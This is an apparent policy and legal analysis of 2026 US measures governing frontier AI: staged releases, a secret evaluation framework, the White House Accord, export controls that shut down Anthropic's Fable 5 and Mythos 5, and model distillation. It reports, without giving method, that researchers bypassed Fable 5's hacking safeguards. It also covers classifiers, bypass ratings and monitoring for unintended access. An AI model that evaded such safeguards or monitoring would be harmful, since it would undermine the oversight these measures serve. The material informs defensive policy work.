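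### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

OpenAI was the first company to go through a similar process, before the framework existed. On June 26, 2026, it announced GPT-5.6, a series of three models, the strongest of which is called Sol. It said it would begin the release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group included around 20 organizations. The Next Web (2026) describes the release as the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

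According to TechSpot, the request followed concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office about proliferation. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

Accounts differ on who chose the customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. Bloomberg, as cited by The Next Web, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. The difference matters legally, but in practice a company that has agreed to wait for feedback is unlikely to admit a customer whom officials oppose.

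In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, along with building blocks for an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI placed the model below the "Critical" cyber level in its safety policy and judged it better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. Officials may have had classified results that looked worse, or may have been cautious after Mythos.

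GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend networks, including partners abroad. Two weeks is little time for a hospital to repair its systems, and a foreign user who could not get an account in June could probably open one in July. The delay therefore reduced the risk only to the extent that OpenAI improved its safeguards or others fixed their software in the meantime.

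Google also gave the government early access to a specialized security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, as it disclosed on July 21.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials presented it to companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

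The White House told nobody else what the framework contains. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 approvals, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still confidential and that neither the government nor a developer had to disclose the result of a review or even that one had taken place.

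Twenty-eight organizations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the White House AI framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that officials may need to withhold some parts but ask for the standards, structure and operating details. They argue that Congress needs these to write its own rules, and that secrecy favors the largest companies over small and open-source developers. Stan (2026) makes the same argument about competition in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

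A small company that hosts a closed model may have to decide whether to submit it for testing without knowing the rules, while a larger competitor can plan its release around them. CNA reported in August that officials had told developers the tests would not cover open-weight models, but an open-source developer that was not briefed cannot check the exemption's terms.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train a model on published questions, which would make its score a poor measure of its real ability. A list of intrusions that NSA considers difficult but possible would also interest foreign hackers. Neither reason applies to the length of each stage, the way officials choose partners, or the rules for showing a model to an allied government.

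OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review before releasing it in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", but he had good reason to be polite about officials who would review his next model. Without published findings, outsiders can't tell whether the review changed Astra's safeguards or its first group of users.

### Whether British testers may see the models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, also tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It and its American counterpart once tested a model jointly, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. In 2026 the US government began to treat British access to these models as something it should control.

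Politico reported in September that the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to show Britain's AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

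Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to a set of American organizations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before release. American officials had asked the companies to wait for the American review but had not banned British tests, so the two cases are consistent if the review of Astra had already finished.

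The White House's reasoning has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws in common software could help any government that gets it early break into other countries' networks, and friendly governments spy too. But British and American organizations use much of the same software, so when AISI finds a flaw, it can help protect both countries. A second group of testers also makes more attempts and uses different methods, which increases the chance of catching a rare ability. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had argued in July that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared crisis.

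Washington reversed the policy within weeks. On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He was confident about the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Telegraph had reported the change a day earlier, and neither the companies nor Trump's spokespeople immediately commented to Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

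Nobody outside the government and the companies it briefed knows whether the August framework itself limits sharing with allies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unanswered on October 13. The quick reversal suggests that the restriction was an informal request, which officials could withdraw or repeat at any time. AISI also has its own arrangements with developers, whereas other allied governments may have neither its staff nor its influence in Washington.

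### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, did not sign.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stops them from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team makes sure these controls work and fixes problems. An outside auditor also checks the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

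The Accord looks like a successor to the June order, but it does a different job.

| | Order of June 2 | Accord of September 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model or its controls | Government agencies, with NSA deciding which models are covered | The company and an auditor it hires |
| When | Before release to trusted partners | During training and deployment |
| Dangers covered | Advanced cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that gain unintended access |
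| Who gets the model first | Developer and government choose together | No provision |
| Who learns the results | The government, and developers as appropriate | The company's board |
| Penalty for not taking part | None stated | None stated |

The Accord covers more dangers than the June order, and it could catch problems that arise after release. But its auditor checks whether a company's controls work, not what a model would give a foreign military. A company could comply fully with the Accord and still sell a dangerous model to customers in any country that export law allows. It could also comply without showing the government anything before release, so the June order remains more useful for controlling proliferation.

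The Accord had few details on timing until administration officials met the signatories on December 3. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but it will be harder to judge an auditor whose client pays it and helps write the standard.

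The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks could cause antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles, and Illinois has already made safety audits a legal requirement. Unlike the Accord, a federal law would create legal consequences for a company that ignored its auditor.

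### Whether this is licensing

Critics say the administration has created a license for frontier models without calling it one. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called it an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" regime built from existing legal powers. Lawyers make a similar point more cautiously. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) refers to a "not-so 'voluntary'" review, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI cybersecurity order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

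The administration can point out that the June order, unlike a true licensing law, neither requires companies to apply for approval nor punishes those that release a model without it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, note that the order does not penalize companies for staying out, although those that do may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. They also see continuity with Biden, who obtained voluntary testing commitments from developers in 2023.

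The critics' best evidence comes from June. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold back its new models, and Commerce restricted the models when that failed, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. OpenAI received its own request about two weeks later. It called its cooperation voluntary and may have sincerely thought a short preview sensible, but it also knew what had happened when Anthropic refused.

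The critics' description was accurate in June 2026 for a large American company with a closed model. But the pressure came from export law, so it had limits that a license would not have. Commerce can restrict access by foreigners, including those inside the United States, but its power over a release to American citizens alone is much more doubtful. A developer that could reliably check nationality could refuse a request and still sell its model to Americans, although few developers can separate their users that way at short notice.

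Informal pressure is also harder on developers in some respects than a license requirement would be. A license applicant normally knows the standard and can contest the decision. Under the secret framework, officials could treat two similar companies differently without anyone noticing. A good test of the administration's claim would be whether a developer could release a covered model without review and keep its foreign customers, but participation is confidential, so the public might never hear of such a case.

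### What a secret cyber threshold leaves out

The NSA's director designates a model as "covered" based only on its cyber capabilities. A model that is weak at hacking but strong at biology could fall below the threshold, even though a foreign group might gain more from it. Anthropic said in September that it had stopped several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. CAISI does test for biological and chemical risks, but under separate agreements, and a bad result in those tests doesn't make a model "covered" or lead to a joint choice of partners.

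The threshold also leaves out skill at AI research. A foreign laboratory could use a model with that skill to improve its own systems, which would do more for its long-term capability than a few successful intrusions. Adding biology and AI research to the benchmark would require different experts, since NSA knows far more about computer networks than about biology.

Because the threshold is secret, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is out of date. If officials set it at the level of the best models in mid-2026, most new frontier models will exceed it within a year, and reviewers will have more models to examine in the same 30 days. If they raise it to limit the workload, models as capable as the ones that alarmed them in June will be released without review. Officials can make either choice without telling Congress or the public. They could publish the number of models covered,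 the number reviewed and the average length of the reviews without revealing any test questions.

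## Cutting off foreign access to a hosted model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign persons anywhere from using either model without a license, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The US government had never before used export controls to stop people from using an AI model hosted on its developer's servers.

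### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards against hacking requests and sold it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to some members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Soon after the release, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

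Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

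Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, making the deadline 6:51 p.m. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later, so Anthropic took more than four and a half hours to shut the model down for at least one user.

Anthropic said it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off American customers too. Over the weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. On Monday, June 15, Anthropic's technical staff met officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, at the Commerce Department.

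Lutnick eased the ban in a second letter on June 26. The letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It named them in an annex and also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 thus came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. Commerce could list its users by name, which was impossible for a consumer product like Fable 5.

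On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. He wrote that neither model needed a license any longer, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. However, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

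### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Reuters reported this as his reason, but Bloomberg, which saw the same letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports could be right if he named the risk but gave no facts to support it.

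*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If officials first contacted the company that Friday, as Reuters' source said, Anthropic had only hours to respond.

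Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to Commerce's testing center, CAISI. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter, because an is-informed letter does not require the review that a license application gets.

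Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the ban, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. By June 30 it had run its own tests and reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the ban did not deny Chinese hackers any capability shown in the Amazon report, because they could get the same help from Kimi.

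But Anthropic tested only what Fable 5 had done in the reported case, while officials also had to consider what it might do if someone found a broader bypass. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It also says that making a model completely immune to bypasses is probably impossible. However, it says that its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a bypass that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

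The two sides were partly applying different standards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts controls based on added risk with controls based on capability alone. Under the first standard, officials ask what a model gives an adversary that other models don't, so Anthropic's results, if correct, were a strong argument against the ban. The results hardly matter under the second, because a dangerous ability justifies control even if other models share it. Hoefer notes that the second standard is much easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every foreign model can do. It would also cover almost every frontier model, whereas Commerce restricted only Anthropic's two.

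Outsiders have checked few of these claims. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only the company's account of this verdict. Anthropic made the comparison with weaker models itself, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a replication. According to R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that opposed the ban, a security researcher who reviewed the Amazon findings saw them as ordinary defensive work. She could judge how serious the findings were, but her review doesn't confirm what Kimi can do.

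The government has published no evidence that any country's military intelligence was about to get the models. Hoefer notes that a press report of a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos rested on a single source, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. Semafor reported a separate concern about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Either concern would be a better reason to restrict Mythos 5 than the bypass, but neither explains why Commerce also restricted Fable 5.

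Kessler's testimony is also hard to reconcile with the verdict that Anthropic attributes to CAISI. If the center considered even the old safeguards extremely strong, its work was an odd basis for a ban. CAISI may have tested those safeguards only after the letter went out, or it may have been more worried about Mythos 5. Commerce could clarify this by publishing the test dates.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

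No earlier is-informed letter had been as broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick relied on one provision in ECRA and one in the EAR, and each causes difficulties for him.

The first is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. It helps Commerce that the text lists informing a person that a license is required as an example of an interim control. But the section applies to technologies that agencies have already identified through an interagency process with public comment. BIS asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but that is only one step in the process.

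Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed the required process or claimed a right to skip it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. Kessler later admitted that there had been no interagency review, which makes the first question harder for Commerce to answer.

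The second provision, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce's best argument is that a hosted model has no fixed destination. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in the name of a company in Toronto, so a license requirement for China alone would achieve little. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk a factual basis, but finds no precedent for extending this provision to every foreign person, whatever the country or use. The objection is strong because almost anything sold online could reach a Chinese officer the same way, and if that possibility were enough, the provision's list of countries would hardly limit BIS.

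#### Is the model "technology"?

Even a valid license requirement must have something to control. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the EAR definition uses "required" instead of "necessary". Lutnick did not say which item the two models were necessary for. According to Mayer Brown, the EAR definition includes the word "models" but has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone had AI models of this kind in mind.

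Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit the weights best. But Fable 5's users never received the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees. For everyone else, he offers Commerce a better theory, that a single answer from the model might count as technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. Anthropic does send that answer to the user, who may be abroad.

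Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. A narrower letter, requiring a license only for answers that explain how to use controlled cyber tools, would have had a firmer legal basis. Anthropic could then have tried to comply by filtering those answers while keeping the model available.

#### Is a reply to a prompt a "release"?

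For foreigners inside the United States, the order depended on the deemed-export rule, which covers only a release of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and the pending Remote Access Security Act also weaken Commerce's position. Commerce could respond that access gradually reveals the technology through distillation.

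The Harvard Law Review essay answers this by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people can barely read. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, although engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If a person who holds the whole program has not received a deemed export, it is hard to see why someone who receives only a model's answers has. However, the exclusion does not cover sending object code abroad, so the comparison helps a foreign user in California more than one in Canada. BIS could also argue that distillation recovers more of what makes a model valuable than reverse engineering usually recovers from a program.

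The EAR also exempt published software, which the essay considers a plausible defense for Fable 5. Commerce can reply that Anthropic let the public use the model but never offered a copy. That reply undermines Commerce's own case. If answering a prompt releases the model, then Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to anyone who signed up, and it begins to look published, but if answering releases nothing, foreigners in the United States need no license to use it. This defense would do little for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners.

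Commerce's case is therefore strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights. It is arguable for dangerous answers sent abroad and weak for ordinary use by foreigners living in the United States, but the June 12 letter treated all three the same.

#### Other laws the government could have used

Treasury's sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) already restrict some cloud services to Russia. But IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of Commerce's is-informed letter.

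Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified. BIS would first have to decide which technical features make a model dangerous. This would take longer than writing a letter, but the same limits could apply to every developer.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked the federal district court in Washington to strike down the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA.

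The company dropped the suit (No. 1:26-cv-02225) after it regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on any of the questions above.

HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by negotiating than by going to court. That was probably true for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and needed its best products back quickly. But when companies negotiate, a ban lasting a few weeks will usually end before a court can rule on it. Judges sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too short to litigate in time, and a future plaintiff could cite the June episode to argue that a ban meets this test.

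### Four ways to restrict access

Officials who want to keep a hosted model away from a foreign adversary can restrict access by nationality, location, organization or capability. Each approach requires the developer to verify something different.

| Access depends on | What the developer must verify | Who is shut out by mistake | What allies lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Each person's citizenship or residence status, and that this person is using the account | Americans who fail the check, or all of them if there is no check | All access, even for their citizens working in the United States |
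| Location | Where the user really is | Americans abroad | All access from home, unless officials exempt their countries |
| Organization | Who owns each organization and who uses its accounts | Small companies, universities and independent researchers | Access until Washington approves their organizations |
| Capability | That the safeguards stop dangerous requests and few others | Programmers and network defenders with harmless requests | Some defensive uses of the model |

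#### Nationality

To restrict access by nationality, a developer would have to check each user's documents and make sure nobody else used the account. It would also have to do this for people who use the model through another company's app. Suppose 100 million people in the United States use a model and 4 million of them are foreign persons under the EAR. If a document check is right 99 percent of the time for both groups, it will wrongly reject 960,000 people who are entitled to use the model and admit 40,000 foreign persons. A foreign intelligence agency needs only one working account. It could also pay an American to pass on the answers, and R Street Institute points out that nothing in the June order would have prevented this.

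Such checks may become more common anyway. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the ban to say it may collect users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on nationality.

A nationality rule can also shut out the people best placed to fix the problem. Rozenshtein warned that the order might bar some of Anthropic's researchers from the models they were supposed to make safe. Commerce exempted the company's foreign employees two weeks later. Any similar order should exempt the developer's foreign employees from the start.

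#### Location

Blocking by location is much easier, because the developer can see each request's internet address. Foreign users can get around the block with a commercial VPN, which makes a request appear to come from another country, but the block would still stop casual users. Officials could also exempt allied countries. A location block would not have satisfied the June 12 letter, which also covered foreigners inside the United States, and it would have cut off American diplomats and companies overseas unless they connected through the United States.

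#### Organization

Restricting access by organization is practical when only a few hundred users need checking. Commerce took this approach with Mythos 5 on June 26, and it let approved organizations keep their foreign employees on the job. The developer can hold each organization responsible for its own accounts and investigate unusual use. But one dishonest employee or hacked account can give an outsider full access to the model, so the checks have to continue after approval.

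The list also determines who can fix their software first. Every organization approved on June 26 was American, according to Chatham House. Anthropic said at the end of June that it was trying to add foreign partners, but a hospital in Canada that used the same software as one in Ohio had to wait. Small companies without contacts in Washington are likely to wait longest under any such list.

#### Capability

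A developer can instead leave the model available to everyone and block dangerous requests. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect hacking requests and stop the model from answering them. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The company acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate bypasses, so repeated attempts leave a record.

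This approach treats Canadian and American users alike, so it burdens allies the least. But it depends most heavily on the safeguards, and it can't stop a skilled attacker who finds a bypass nobody else knows about. Independent testing is therefore essential, and it needs to measure both how often the safeguards fail and how often they block harmless work.

The arrangement after the June 30 letter combined the last two approaches. Anthropic offered Fable 5 worldwide with stronger safeguards, and Mythos 5 only to approved organizations. The same combination would be a sensible starting point for another government facing a similar model. A location block could be added with little effort. Nationality checks are most useful for the few employees who can access the weights.

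### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarizes three commitments that Lutnick listed in his June 30 letter. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The letter doesn't say how quickly Anthropic must report an incident or what it must do if officials want to delay a release.

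Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments the same day. It promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also tell the government about serious bypasses of the safeguards, share threat reports with it before publishing them, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It would work with officials and competitors on a voluntary industry-wide standard. It is unclear which of these promises are binding. Anthropic may regard some as voluntary offers, while Commerce could treat a broken promise as a reason to restore the ban.

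### What could trigger another ban

Commerce may reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The firm notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane had represented Legion and was hardly neutral, but the House members had already raised many of the same gaps. They asked what evidence Commerce needed, whether it held every model to the same standard, who could restore access and whether other developers would receive similar letters.

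Anthropic's proposal for rating bypasses could fill part of this gap. It would score each one on four questions:

- How much does it add to what a user can already do with other tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it make possible?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else learn the method?

By Anthropic's account, the reported bypass would have scored low on the first two questions. Anthropic drafted the scale after its own product had been banned, and its partners include other AI developers. Officials would therefore have reason to test the scale on other cases before relying on it. They would also need to say what score justifies a warning, a repair deadline or a ban, because Anthropic intends the scale to guide developers' responses and sets no thresholds for government action.

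### Allies, customers and later use

According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but Washington cut it off within days. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. The G7 countries discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, which would help countries in the scheme but leave others no better off.

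The R Street Institute argues that the ban drew attention to the risk of depending on American suppliers, a problem for an administration that wants foreign governments to buy American AI. But few governments could replace a frontier model on short notice, so at first they are likely just to be more cautious, and may keep a second supplier or an open-weight model ready as a backup.

The law firm Spencer Fane advises customers to include terms in their contracts for government shutdowns, with reduced fees at first and a right to leave if the outage lasts. It also suggests requiring suppliers to warn customers about a pending export order, but the letter to Anthropic allowed only 90 minutes, so the company could hardly have given useful warning.

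By September, relations between Commerce and Anthropic had improved. Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), and said the company had done what the government asked. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, one court permanently blocked a key designation against the company, while an appeals court upheld another, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

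No second order of this kind against an AI developer had become public by early December 2026. These letters are confidential, so Commerce may have sent others. The public would quickly notice one that shut down a popular model, but might never hear of one that kept a developer from offering a new model abroad. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the testing process in Trump's June 2 order.

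## Preventing rivals from training on American models' outputs

A competitor with an account can train its own model on a hosted model's answers. During 2026 American officials came to treat large, covert campaigns by Chinese companies to do this as theft. Up to early December, they responded mostly with warnings, shared intelligence and threats of sanctions.

### How distillation works

A developer first assembles questions on a subject, for example ten thousand programming problems. It sends them to a strong model, the teacher, and stores the answers. Next it discards the bad ones, which is easiest in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the result or run the code. It then trains its own model, the student, on the answers that remain. For each answer, the training reduces this sum:

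−Σ log p(next token | question and answer so far)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote. As the sum falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

The teacher model can also score several attempts by the student model at the same task, and the developer then trains the student to repeat the best ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude as a grader in this way.

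Most large developers use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Meta openly described using it throughout the training of its Muse Glimmer model, according to Caixin Global (2026). In July 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended "legitimate AI distillation" while condemning covert copying on an industrial scale, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. The administration therefore objects to how a company gets the outputs it trains on and whose technology it copies. This distinction is difficult to write into law because the training is the same whether the distillation is legitimate or covert.

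### What the student learns

In its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek described producing about 800,000 training examples, most of them with its own R1 model, and training a much smaller Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B, on them. In the same year Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained a version of that Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

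Both teams tested their student models on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model by trial and error, without a teacher model.

| Model | Examples from a teacher | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before this training | None | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, trial and error | None | 47.0% | 55.0% |
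| Qwen, taught by Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, taught by R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 itself | – | 79.8% | 71.5% |

Training on the 800,000 examples closed about 86 percent of the gap between Qwen and R1 in mathematics, but only 58 percent in science, where a model needs more factual knowledge. The comparison is rough because the teams used different teacher models and slightly different versions of Qwen. R1 also has about twenty times as many parameters as Qwen, so a larger student model might have closed more of the gap.

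A thousand well-chosen examples produced roughly half the improvement that 800,000 did. Limiting how many answers each customer can collect will therefore make it harder to copy a broad range of skills, but may hardly affect a competitor who wants only one.

A model trained on another model's outputs gains little skill at tasks those outputs don't cover. In the 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters, but barely improved at tasks missing from the training data. They had at most 13 billion parameters, and their training data included little of ChatGPT's reasoning, so the result may understate what newer methods achieve.

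Anthropic also warns that models trained on another model's outputs are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible for a model trained on programming answers, since those include few refusals, but the company published no test of the claim.

A developer that distills another company's model doesn't learn how to build that model's successor. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Qwen model on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and their translations. They cautioned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times.

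### What American developers reported

The accusations began with DeepSeek. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then at the White House, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, Newsday reported.

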